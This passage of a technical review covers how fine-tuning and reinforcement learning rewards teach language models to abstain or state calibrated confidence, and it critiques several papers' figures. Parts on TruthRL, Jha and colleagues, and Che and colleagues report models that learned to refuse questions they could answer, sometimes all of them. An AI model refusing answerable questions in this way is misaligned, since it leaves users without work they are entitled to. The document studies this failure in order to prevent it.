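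They chose Nova Lite because it tends to give short answers and does not reason at length before replying. They had earlier tried DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which produced long chains of reasoning even for unanswerable questions. They stopped this by placing the marker that ends the model's reasoning just before the answer in every training example, so the model learned to answer at once. They don't report whether the model got fewer answers right without its reasoning, which could matter for questions that combine facts from distant parts of a document.

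To fine-tune the model they used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights alone and adds a small adapter. If W is one of the model's weight matrices, the adapted model uses

W′ = W + s · BA

Training adjusts two thin matrices, B and A, and s scales their effect. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With an inner dimension, or rank, of 32, B and A together hold about 262,000, or 1.6% as many. Burchard and Halperin chose LoRA because they consider it the best way to preserve the base model's understanding of language.

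Their main worry was overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of its training examples and does worse on new ones. To limit this, they used 50% dropout, which switches off a random half of the adapter's inputs at each training step. They also used early stopping: they deliberately trained for too long, found the epoch (a full pass through the training data) with the lowest error on separate validation questions, and stopped the final run at that epoch.

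The table gives their results. The ranges in the last column are validation errors from runs that went on too long. The figures for the three runs of two epochs are hallucination rates on a 10,000-example test set.

| Training examples | Epochs | Dropout | Alpha | Learning rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 | 50% | 128 | 32 | 7.5% |
| 10,000 | 2–4 | 50% | 192 | 28 | 1.0%–3.9% |
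| 10,000 | 2–4 | 50% | 32 | 24 | 1.5%–2.6% |
| 10,000 | 2–4 | 1% | 32 | 24 | 1.6%–4.0% |
| 2,500 | 2 | 50% | 192 | 28 | 3.3% |
| 10,000 | 2 | 50% | 192 | 28 | 0.17% |
| 30,000 | 2 | 50% | 192 | 16 | 0.03% |

Burchard and Halperin treat alpha as controlling the adapter's size, although in LoRA's usual definition alpha controls the scale s. The learning rates are presumably multipliers, since an ordinary learning rate is a small fraction of one.

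They conclude that the quantity and diversity of the training data mattered most. The clearest support is the drop from 3.3% to 0.17% when they went from 2,500 examples to 10,000 and changed nothing else. In the step to 30,000 they also lowered the learning rate, so the extra data may not account for all of the final improvement. Each of these runs lasted two epochs, so a larger dataset also meant more training, from 5,000 examples processed in the smallest run to 60,000 in the largest. They never varied diversity while holding quantity fixed.

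The hallucination rate is the percentage of unanswerable questions to which the model gives anything except "Unknown", so it is a fabrication rate in the strict sense. Burchard and Halperin don't say how many of the 10,000 test examples were unanswerable (if all of them were, 0.03% is three replies). They suggest that one could also read the rate as an F1 score, but F1 also depends on correct answers, and they report no accuracy on answerable questions. They also don't give a rate for Nova Lite before fine-tuning. It might already have fabricated very few answers with the same system prompt, so it's impossible to tell how much the training achieved.

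In the table, the validation error with alpha at 192 and 10,000 examples never fell below 1.0% during the long training run, yet the two-epoch run with the same settings had a hallucination rate of 0.17%. The two figures probably measure different things. Burchard and Halperin do not define validation error, but if it also counts wrong or needless replies to answerable questions, those could account for much of the gap.

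### What ordinary fine-tuning does to token probabilities

Burchard and Halperin describe no special loss for tilting the probabilities, and they may not need one. Ordinary fine-tuning already minimises the negative log-probability of each target token, a loss L called cross-entropy. Its slope with respect to the logit of token i is

∂L/∂z_i = p_i − y_i

where y_i is 1 for the target and 0 for every other token. The slope is negative for the target, so a training step raises its logit. It is positive for the others, so the step lowers them, and the most probable wrong token falls furthest.

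In the example of the missing bonus, one false figure had a logit of 2.0, "Unknown" had 1.5 and a second false figure had 0. The model therefore abstained only 35% of the time. Suppose fine-tuning raises the logit of "Unknown" to 2.5 and leaves the other two unchanged. The exponentials of the three logits are then 7.39, 12.18 and 1.00, which add up to 20.57.

| Temperature | First false figure | "Unknown" | Second false figure |
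|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 59% | 5% |
| 0.25 | 12% | 88% | under 0.1% |
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

"Unknown" is now the top choice, and no temperature setting could have changed the order that way. Lowering the temperature now improves this model, although it previously made it worse.

Training continues after the model ranks the replies in the right order. When "Unknown" has a probability of 59%, the loss is still 0.52, and it reaches zero only at a probability of one, which no finite logit can produce. Further training on the example therefore keeps raising the logit of "Unknown", though by less each time. The model abstains about 95% of the time at a logit of 5, and about 99.96% at 10. Any fine-tuning on questions with a single right reply pushes probabilities towards zero and one in the same way, including the fine-tuning that teaches models to answer everything.

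By the same arithmetic, a fabrication rate is weak evidence about token probabilities. A model sampling at a temperature of 1 would need a logit of about 10.2 for "Unknown" to fabricate on only 0.03% of attempts at this question. With greedy decoding, any logit above 2.0 would prevent fabrication completely. Burchard and Halperin report neither the temperature of their test nor any token probabilities, so their result is consistent with extreme probabilities or with fairly modest ones that rank the right token first.

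Burchard and Halperin's training method limits sharpening in some ways. Longer training usually makes a model's probabilities on its training examples more extreme, but they stop early because longer training raised the error on new questions. They also use dropout, which makes the training examples harder to memorise. This suggests that the model did well because it learned to rank "Unknown" first on unfamiliar questions, and that very extreme probabilities were at most a by-product.

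### Losses that sharpen and losses that calibrate

Cross-entropy pushes a probability to one only if the target is always the same. Suppose a model can't distinguish between two kinds of report, and the right reply is "Unknown" for 70% of them and a figure for the other 30%. If the model abstains with probability p, its average loss is

−0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p)

The average loss is 0.61 when p is 70%, 1.39 when it is 99% and 2.07 when it is 99.9%. It is lowest when the model gives the true proportion, and much higher when the model is far too confident. Statisticians call a loss that is lowest at the true proportion a proper scoring rule. The Brier score is another, and some reinforcement learning methods base their rewards on it.

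Fine-tuning with a proper scoring rule often produces overconfident models because the loss is proper for the training examples but gives no guarantee about new ones. A large model can usually find something that distinguishes one training example from another, even if it is only the name of the company, so with enough passes it can memorise every target. It can then reach 99% confidence on all of them while getting only 70% of similar new questions right. Developers can reduce this overconfidence with held-out questions, as Burchard and Halperin did, or with softer targets, as Seal does by giving part of the target to its reject token.

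Another group of methods pushes token probabilities towards zero or one without using any targets. Entropy minimisation trains a model to reduce the entropy H of its token probabilities, the same measure of spread that R-Tuning applied to repeated answers. A training step that reduces H changes each logit in proportion to p_i (ln p_i + H), so a token's logit rises only if its probability p_i is greater than e^(−H). In the original bonus example, H is 0.88 and this threshold is about 41%. The step therefore raises the logit of the false figure, which has a probability of 57%, and lowers the logit of "Unknown", which has a probability of 35%.

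The next table compares one training step of each kind, with a step size of 1 and the simplifying assumption that training can move each logit independently.

| | First false figure | "Unknown" | Second false figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 57% | 35% | 8% |
| Cross-entropy with "Unknown" as target | 30% | 63% | 7% |
| Entropy minimisation | 64% | 30% | 6% |

Both steps make the distribution sharper, but they move it in opposite directions. Further entropy minimisation would push the probability of the false answer towards 100%. This would have the same effect as using a low temperature at generation time, except that it would be permanent.

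Rewarding a model for its own confidence can be equivalent to minimizing its entropy. If a model samples an answer and receives that answer's log-probability as its reward, its average reward is Σ_i p_i ln p_i, which equals −H, the negative of the entropy. This reward doesn't depend on whether the answer is true.

These methods can be useful when a model's most probable answer is usually right, because they make it give that answer more consistently. In practice they can also change which replies are most probable, since a training step on one question alters weights that the model uses for others. But they can strengthen a preference for an answer whether or not it is justified. When DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, the disagreement was a useful warning. Sharpening the model's probabilities without the true date could make it repeat a single wrong date every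 time.

Burchard and Halperin's training has targets, which is its main advantage over entropy minimisation. Its quality depends on whether those targets are right and whether the model applies them correctly to new documents. Pushing token probabilities towards zero or one doesn't make the targets more accurate or help the model apply them.

### When the model is confidently wrong

Suppose a model gives its correct answers a probability of 90% and its wrong answers 60%, with the remaining probability on a single alternative each time. A confidence threshold of 75% would remove every wrong answer. If all the logits are multiplied by ten, the wrong answers rise to 98.3% and the correct ones to within one part in three billion of 100%, so the same threshold accepts every answer.

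In this example the information is preserved, because the correct answers still rank higher. An operator with labelled test questions could restore the earlier result by moving the threshold to 99%. But that requires precise probabilities, and a system that rounds them to the nearest tenth of a percent would leave only a narrow gap between 98.3% and 100%. If training took every probability to one, there would be no gap. Unlike uniform multiplication, fine-tuning can also change the ranking.

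Much of the software for catching hallucinations relies on this signal. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for such software, includes a group of detectors based on token likelihoods. One of them is perplexity, a measure of how improbable a reply was on average:

Perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ_t ln p_t)

Here n is the number of tokens in the reply and p_t is the probability the model gave to token t. A model that gave every token it produced a probability of one would have a perplexity of one on every reply, true or false. A hospital using such a model could not use perplexity to decide which replies to send to a clinician.

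Some evidence from finance suggests that low uncertainty is already a poor guide to whether an answer is sound. *Detecting AI Hallucinations in Finance* (Singha, 2025) tested detectors using GPT-3.5-turbo and a balanced set of 200 answers to financial questions, which included synthetic hallucinations. A detector that used only semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.50, no better than chance. Semantic entropy is calculated by sampling several answers, grouping those with the same meaning and measuring the spread across the groups. The AUC is the probability that a detector gives a higher suspicion score to the hallucination in a randomly chosen pair of one hallucination and one sound answer. A detector that also measured how the model used the retrieved evidence had an AUC of 0.89.

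Synthetic errors may exaggerate the contrast, because semantic entropy measures how much a model's own samples disagree, and an error that did not come from the model's uncertainty may not affect that measure. Still, Singha found that the evidence features carried the most weight in the combined detector. For a question about a document, it makes sense to check whether the answer depends on the document, because a model can be very confident of a figure that it would have given without the document.

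Fine-tuning on material from the right field does not remove the problem either. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026), which covers 240 cases, two models fine-tuned on financial data hallucinated numbers substantially more often than their base model, whether the errors were easy or hard to detect (the study used three levels of difficulty). According to the study, invented financial figures can be plausible in size and written in the right style, so the usual strict measures miss many of them. These results are a reason to ask for a comparison with the base model, which the Nova Lite results lack. However, the study does not test Burchard and Halperin's recipe, because its models were not learning to say "Unknown", and it does not show that sharper probabilities caused the errors.

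### Why extraction may be a special case

Burchard and Halperin have a good reply to much of this. When a model is asked for a stranger's birthday, hundreds of dates are plausible, and it should spread its probability among them. But a salary printed in an annual report has one correct value, and a model that reads the report well should give that value a probability close to one, which would be perfectly calibrated. On questions like this, sharpening and calibration both move the probability towards one, and the memory limits that Guo and Li describe matter much less because the facts are in the prompt.

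Sharp probabilities also help a model copy accurately. If it gives each correct token of a 100-token quotation a probability of 99% and samples at a temperature of 1, it will reproduce the whole passage only 37% of the time. At 99.99% per token, it will do so 99% of the time. Greedy decoding would also reproduce the passage, without any extra training, provided the correct token always ranks first, but a model with sharp probabilities is less sensitive to the decoding settings a customer uses.

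Extraction is also easy to check. A simple text search can establish whether a quotation appears in the document, whatever the model's probabilities were.

How well the argument applies to a real workload depends on how many questions have one clear answer in the text, and Burchard and Halperin's own example shows how easily a question can lack one. Their document reports that performance "remained strong through the third quarter" and that revenue grew by 15% year over year. Their question asks for the annual revenue growth, and their target answer is "15%". But year-over-year growth in a third-quarter statement normally compares a quarter, or the first nine months, with the same period a year earlier. If the analyst wants full-year growth, the document does not give it and the right answer is "Unknown", yet training on this example pushes the probability of "15%" towards one.

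The text search would not catch the mistake, because the supporting sentence is in the document, word for word, and contains "15%". A search can confirm that the model did not invent the words, but someone still has to judge whether they answer the question. That judgement is harder when an answer combines several passages. For example, an analyst might ask for the sum of a salary and a bonus that appear fifty pages apart in a document that never states the total.

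An answer of "unknown" is even harder to verify. A reader can confirm a quoted salary from one line, but has to search all of a 200-page report to confirm that it never mentions a bonus, even under another name such as "incentive award". This training is therefore meant to produce the replies that would take a bank's reviewers the most work to check.

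## Rewarding abstention and honest confidence in reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning needs a target reply for every training question. Reinforcement learning instead scores replies that the model writes itself, so nobody has to work out in advance which questions the model can't answer. But the model will learn to abstain only if the scoring makes abstaining worthwhile, and the usual scoring methods don't.

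Most training and testing gives one point for a correct answer and none for anything else. Kalai and colleagues observe that under this rule a guess never scores below "I don't know". A model that guesses a stranger's birthday at random has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while a model that abstains has none. They checked ten widely used benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an abstention may still score below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

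Right-or-wrong grading fails to reward abstention when a question has an answer that the model doesn't know. It does reward abstention on unanswerable questions if the correct answer is listed as "Unknown", as in the examples that Burchard and Halperin generate.

### How a penalty sets the threshold

The remedy is to take points away for errors. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ. If the model's answer has a probability p of being correct, answering earns on average

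p − λ(1 − p)

This is above zero only if p is greater than λ/(1 + λ). A developer who wants the model to answer only above a confidence threshold t therefore sets λ/(1 + λ) equal to t, which gives

λ = t/(1 − t)

The table shows what answering earns on average at four thresholds.

| Threshold | Penalty for an error | Answer 60% likely to be right | 80% likely | 95% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
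| 50% | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

Kalai and colleagues' preprint lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% confidence threshold, but their formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of 67%.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that test designers state the confidence threshold for answering in the instructions, much as some human exams announce that wrong answers lose points. It calls a model behaviourally calibrated if the model abstains correctly at whatever threshold the instructions give. Such a model doesn't have to report a probability, but it has to act as if it had a good estimate of one.

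Reinforcement learning can make a model's confidence a less reliable guide to its accuracy. Plots that OpenAI published in 2023 show that GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, but matched it less closely afterwards. GPT-4 is now an old model, and the plots don't show which part of the training caused the decline, but later experiments with open models suggest a similar effect.

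### TruthRL: three scores instead of two

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the simplest version of the penalty rule. A correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, which puts the confidence threshold for answering at 50%.

They train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm whose details turn out to matter a good deal. The model writes a group of replies to each question. The algorithm then compares the reward r_i of each reply with the rewards of the whole group to get its advantage:

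A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / sd(r)

Here sd(r) is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a group has two replies, an abstention and a false figure. If the grader gives −1 to everything that isn't correct, both advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the question. With three scores, the abstention has an advantage of +1 and the false figure −1. If the group instead contains an abstention and a correct answer, training makes the correct answer more likely and the abstention less likely.

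Wei and colleagues trained Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions for systems that retrieve documents. They tested the models on CRAG and three other sets, both with and without retrieved documents, and used a larger language model to judge the answers. For their version of R-Tuning, they sampled 256 answers to each training question and used "I don't know" as the target only if all of them were wrong. These are the results for the Llama model on CRAG with retrieval:

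| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompting only) | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 53% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% | 51% |
| R-Tuning | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% | 59% |
| Reinforcement learning, right-or-wrong reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 60% |
| TruthRL | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 74% |

The paper's headline result, a fall in hallucinations from 43.5% to 19.4%, compares TruthRL with the untrained model. Both figures are shares of all questions, so they are not fabrication rates. The comparison with the right-or-wrong reward is a fairer test of the method's central idea, because only the scoring differs. In that comparison, TruthRL gave 20.1 percentage points fewer wrong answers and 3.7 points fewer correct ones, so it avoided more than five wrong answers for each correct answer it lost. Averaged over the four test sets,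 it avoided fewer than four.

Wei and colleagues also picked out CRAG questions that almost no method could answer. TruthRL abstained on 84.5% of them and answered the other 15.5% wrongly, while some other methods were wrong nearly every time. These questions have answers, but they are close to unanswerable for a model of this size, so 15.5% is a rough indication of how much fabrication remains.

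Without retrieved documents, Qwen2.5-7B answered more questions correctly after TruthRL than after R-Tuning (18.6% versus 9.8% on average), though it also gave slightly more wrong answers (12.9% versus 11.3%). R-Tuning had taught the model to refuse many questions it could have answered.

The choice of grader mattered as much as the scores. When Wei and colleagues replaced the judging model with a simple rule-based checker, the trained model abstained on nearly every question and got essentially none right. A strict checker probably rejects correct answers because of their wording, which makes answering look riskier than it is. Training on fresh replies also mattered. Direct preference optimisation, which learns from a fixed set of better and worse replies, left wrong answers at 43.7%. Refreshing the set after each round reduced them to 29.5% by the third round, but they rose to 33.9% in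 the fourth.

In another variant, the model earned a full point for abstaining on questions it had always got wrong before training. This slightly lowered the share of correct answers and raised the share of wrong ones to 21.9%. Wei and colleagues blame the fixed labels, which went out of date during training. KARL is meant to avoid this problem.

### Changing the reward for abstention

A 50% threshold is low for a hospital or a bank, since it rewards an answer with a 51% chance of being right. A developer can raise the threshold by giving abstentions a positive score. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention r, answering is worthwhile when 2p − 1 is greater than r, so the threshold is

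t = (1 + r)/2

Wei and colleagues tried values of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, which correspond to thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%. The share of answers that were correct rose from 68% to 74% and then 76%. Raising the value from 0 to 0.5 reduced wrong answers by 3.6 percentage points and correct ones by 6.1. Losing more correct answers than wrong ones is expected here, because raising the threshold from 50% to 75% should remove answers with a 50% to 75% chance of being right.

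In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested more values on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. They added an "I don't know" option to the questions and trained two small models, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B, on about 8,000 of them.

| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Granite: correct / wrong / abstained | Qwen: correct / wrong / abstained |
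|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49% / 51% / 0% | 61% / 39% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46% / 46% / 7% | 60% / 33% / 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% / 6% / 78% | 56% / 27% / 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48% / 10% / 41% |

Jha and colleagues recommend moderate rewards for abstaining, from about −0.25 to 0.3. But within that range Granite went from answering almost everything to answering nothing, so a value that suits one model can stop another from answering at all. Even Qwen, trained at 0.3, lost as many correct answers as wrong ones. Both fell by 17 percentage points compared with the untrained model, which also had the "I don't know" option. The test set had only about 100 questions, so each percentage could be off by about ten points.

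On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite abstained too rarely for reinforcement learning to encourage it, since the method can only reward replies that the model produces. It abstained on 0.03% of problems before training and never after training with an abstention reward of −0.25. The researchers therefore first fine-tuned it on examples in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know". After reinforcement learning with an abstention reward of −0.5, it abstained on 39% of problems, got 35% right (46% before any training) and 26% wrong (54% before). The researchers had expected better results from using "I don't know" only for questions the model got wrong, as R-Tuning does. But that made abstentions so common, at about 60%, that the model did not recover during reinforcement learning.

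### RLCR: scoring the stated confidence

A fixed reward for abstaining also fixes the threshold. If a model instead answers every question and reports how confident it is, an operator can choose the threshold later. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train models to do this with a method called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons about the question, answers it, analyses its own uncertainty and then states a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward is

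R = y − (q − y)²

where y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The second part is the Brier penalty for one answer. A correct answer scores 0.99 at 90% confidence and 0.19 at 10%, while a wrong answer gets only the penalty.

One might worry that a model could do well by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence. With the Brier penalty alone, it could. The deliberate error would score 0, while an honest attempt with a 30% chance of being right would average −0.21. The point for correctness removes this temptation. A model that honestly reports its probability p earns on average

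p − p(1 − p) = p²

This average is never negative and grows with p, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting the true probability that it is. Other proper scoring rules may not work here. With a logarithmic penalty, the honest attempt would average 0.30 − 0.61 = −0.31, and the deliberate error would again score higher.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed neither, one or both of these paragraphs, for a third of the questions each, so the model often had incomplete evidence. This setup is closer than most tests to the analyst's problem of a missing bonus, though the grading still required an answer to every question.

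Expected calibration error here is the gap between confidence and accuracy, averaged over ten bins of answers sorted by confidence and weighted by the number of answers in each bin. The AUC here measures how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones.

| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
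| Same model, confidence from token probabilities | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Same model, confidence from a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error while lowering accuracy by less than a point. The model's ability to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones improved much less. A model with 62.1% accuracy that attached 62.1% confidence to every answer would have a Brier score of 0.235, and RLCR's 0.21 is only slightly better. Most of the improvement over the right-or-wrong reward therefore comes from removing overconfidence across all answers.

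Token probabilities had the highest AUC in the table but were far too high. Damani and colleagues explain that the model usually commits to an answer while reasoning, which makes the tokens of its final answer nearly certain. An operator could still use these probabilities to rank answers, but would need labelled questions to find a sensible threshold.

Training on mathematics with RLCR reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. The separate classifier also reached 0.10 and was better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.78 against RLCR's 0.67. But the classifier was a second model of the same size, which the operator would have to run alongside the first. A short round of supervised training on examples of uncertainty analysis raised RLCR's AUC to 0.78.

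The reward accounts for more of the improvement in calibration than the written analysis does. Asking the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards to analyse its uncertainty reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Telling the RLCR model to skip the analysis raised its error to 0.09 but shortened its replies from 249 tokens to 113.

On questions unlike its training data, the trained model still sometimes gave mutually exclusive answers in different attempts, with such high confidence in each that the total exceeded 100%.

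### Behavioural calibration: a threshold the user sets

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, first tried the direct approach that Kalai and colleagues had proposed. They put a random threshold t in each training prompt and penalised errors by t/(1 − t). The model abstained about equally often at every threshold, and abstained too much even when the prompt specified no penalty for errors.

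They then had the model state a confidence q instead, and let the software withhold the answer if q was below the user's threshold. To reward the stated confidence, they averaged over all the thresholds a user might choose. For a threshold t, they gave 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for an abstention, which makes answering worthwhile exactly when p is above t. The system would answer at every threshold up to q and abstain at every higher one, so with all thresholds equally likely the average reward is

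R = q(2y − 1) + ∫_q^1 (2t − 1) dt = 2qy − q²

Because y is either 0 or 1, this equals y − (q − y)², the reward that Damani and colleagues use. Damani and colleagues started from the theory of forecasting, and Wu and colleagues from users with different tolerances for error. Wu and colleagues also tried giving more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1, which leads to a logarithmic reward that they cut off at the extremes to keep it bounded.

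A third version does not require the model to state its confidence. The main training algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), already trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward a reply will get. This version uses the critic's final prediction as the confidence.

They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on BeyondAIME, which has 100 very hard ones. Their main measure compares the ratio of correct to wrong answers, averaged over all thresholds, with the ratio when the model answers everything. An answer with confidence q survives a share q of the thresholds. The measure therefore reduces to something simple:

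Gain = ln(average confidence in correct answers / average confidence in wrong answers)

The last column below combines this gain with each model's accuracy to give the number of correct answers per wrong one, averaged over the thresholds.

| Model | Accuracy when answering everything | Gain | Correct answers per wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 29.1% | 0.08 | 0.4 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.1% | 0.10 | 0.6 |
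| Stated confidence, Brier reward | 39.5% | 0.80 | 1.5 |
| Stated confidence, logarithmic reward | 36.4% | 1.10 | 1.7 |
| Critic's prediction | 38.7% | 1.20 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5, prompted for its confidence | 68.0% | 0.21 | 2.6 |

Wu and colleagues' small model gave 0.6 correct answers per wrong one when trained with the right-or-wrong reward and between 1.5 and 2.1 when trained with their method, with no loss of accuracy. This comparison is more informative than the one they stress, in which the small model had a much larger gain than GPT-5, then a leading model. The small model distinguished its good answers from its bad ones far better, but GPT-5 solved so many more problems that it still gave fewer wrong answers for each correct one.

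The method also extends to individual steps of a solution, so that a system can highlight doubtful steps instead of withholding the whole answer. The grader checks only the final answer, so the confidences for each step must be combined into a single number. Multiplying them lets a model remain overconfident about every step, because ten steps at 80% each still give a plausible 11% overall. Using the lowest confidence instead pushes the model to identify its weakest step. This worked better for individual steps, with a gain of 0.30 compared with 0.18 for multiplication.

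*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) proposes an all-or-nothing reward for long factual answers. The reward depends on checking the whole reply against retrieved documents, so one invented statement forfeits it even if every other statement is true.

### Why the model ignored the threshold

Wu and colleagues attributed the failure of thresholds in the prompt to noisy training. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) identifies a more specific cause in the way GRPO calculates advantages. Suppose the model writes eight replies, of which two are abstentions and six are wrong. The wrong replies score −1 at a 50% threshold and −9 at a 90% threshold. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which is also nine times larger at 90%, so the difference cancels. At both thresholds, the abstentions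 get an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong replies get −0.58.

The same cancellation happens whenever a group contains only two different scores. Groups with all three outcomes preserve some of the penalty's effect, but He and colleagues found that such groups were rare and became rarer during training. Training therefore gave the model almost no incentive to use the threshold in the prompt.

RLEC subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. This restores the effect of the penalty but lets questions with high thresholds dominate training, since the penalty grows without limit as the threshold t approaches 1. To counter this, He and colleagues multiply all three scores by (1 − t)^b, which is positive and so doesn't change when answering is worthwhile. At b = 0 the scores are the original ones, and at b = 1 a correct answer scores 1 − t and a wrong one −t. The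 model learned to distinguish between thresholds when b was fixed at 0, but its abstention rate swung sharply, and it didn't learn the distinction when b was fixed at 1. They therefore raise b gradually from 0 to 1.

Researchers trained two Qwen3 models on 15,000 mathematics problems and 15,000 HotpotQA questions, with prompts that stated thresholds between 0 and 90%. On eight benchmarks, raising the threshold from 10% to 90% increased the smaller model's abstention rate from about 19% to 49% and the accuracy of its answers from about 68% to 81%. That accuracy was still below the 90% the prompt asked for.

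The shortfall was much larger on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of obscure factual questions. The smaller model could answer fewer than 5% of them. Across thresholds from 0 to 90%, its accuracy fell short by an average of 38 percentage points, compared with 39 after ordinary reinforcement learning. It abstained more often, but most of the answers it gave were wrong, so a user who asks for 90% reliability on questions like these can't count on getting it.

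He and colleagues also compared RLEC with RLCR, withholding RLCR's answers when its stated confidence was below the threshold. RLEC came closer to the requested accuracy with both models. On a measure that rewards correct answers and penalises errors, it scored higher than RLCR with the larger model but lower with the smaller one (0.214 against 0.235). RLEC also allowed finer control, responding to changes of a single percentage point on a set of competition mathematics problems, whereas RLCR's stated confidences were all multiples of 10%.

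### When the model stops answering

GRPO trains a model by comparing replies within a group. If every reply in the group is an abstention, all the rewards are equal and all the advantages are zero. The model then gets no signal to resume answering that question, even if it could answer correctly.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, show how training can drive a model into this state. Let a be the probability that the model answers a question, and v the logit that controls it. If an answer earns m = p − λ(1 − p) on average, the expected reward is am, and its slope with respect to v is

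a(1 − a)m

When the model answers half the time, a(1 − a) is 0.25. When the model answers 1% of the time, a(1 − a) is about 0.01, so training pushes it toward answering about 25 times less strongly, even on a question well worth answering.

Developers usually add a KL penalty, which penalizes the model for moving too far from the original, and expect it to prevent this kind of drift. Che and colleagues prove that the penalty's effect on v contains the same factor a(1 − a), so it weakens as a approaches 0 or 1, which is when the developer needs it.

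Models learn to abstain too often when answering every question would lose points on average. With a 90% threshold, a model that is right on 60% of questions loses an average of 3 points per question if it answers them all. Training therefore lowers its general tendency to answer. Because the model uses the same parameters for every question, it also becomes less likely to answer questions on which it is 95% likely to be right. As it stops answering, its average reward rises from −3 towards 0, so a developer who watches only the reward sees steady improvement while the share of questions answered falls towards zero.

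GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes this worse. If the model answers in only one of eight replies and abstains in the rest, that answer's advantage is +2.65 if correct and −2.65 if wrong, whatever the nominal penalty. The effective penalty is therefore 1, so the algorithm would encourage answers with a more than 50% chance of being right. A nominal penalty of 4.5 should instead set that threshold at 82%. He and colleagues found a less extreme form of the same flaw.

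Che and colleagues found that, within ten training steps, a 1.5-billion-parameter model stopped answering questions it could still solve. A 7-billion-parameter model eventually began answering again, but they ran that experiment only once. Their mathematical results cover simplified models. The result for whole replies assumes that the model has separate parameters for answers and refusals, which ordinary language models do not.

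Still, their condition fits Jha and colleagues' medical results well. Granite answered 46.8% of the questions correctly before training. At thresholds of 25% and 37.5%, answering every question would have brought more reward than abstaining, and the model kept answering. At 50% and 65%, abstaining would have brought more reward, and the model abstained on 78% and 100% of the questions, respectively. Qwen's accuracy before training was 67.5%, above all four thresholds, and it never collapsed into abstention. A developer could make this comparison before training, since it requires only the model's accuracy and the chosen threshold.

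Che and colleagues fix this by making the model answer every question and state its confidence, and applying the threshold only after training. They score the confidence with a proper scoring rule and add a reward for correctness, as RLCR does. Because the model must always answer, it can't avoid this score by abstaining. With the Brier penalty, the slope of the expected reward with respect to the stated confidence q is 2(p − q), where p is the probability that the answer is correct. If a model states zero confidence in an answer that is 80% likely to be right, the slope is 1.6, so training strongly pushes the confidence up. In their experiments, this method improved coverage, accuracy and calibration together.

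RLEC's results suggest that the change isn't always necessary, because its model could abstain during training and still answered about half the questions at a 90% threshold. RLEC differs helpfully from the setting Che and colleagues criticise in that it doesn't divide by the standard deviation and it mixes in low thresholds, at which answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining. With either approach, developers should track coverage on questions the model could answer before training, since the reward alone may not reveal a collapse in coverage.

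RLEC's model can reply "I don't know" by itself, but a model trained to report its confidence still produces a figure for the missing bonus, perhaps with 5% confidence. The bank's software then has to remove that figure before anyone reads it.

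## Changing decoding or adding checks instead of retraining

Software can also withhold doubtful answers from a model not trained to abstain, as long as it has a measure of confidence or a way to check the answer. A bank that uses this approach leaves the model's weights alone and changes the decoding settings, the prompt or the surrounding software. It can test each change separately and undo any that does harm. If a check blocks an answer, an auditor can read the rule that blocked it, but can't read such a rule from the weights that fine-tuning changes.

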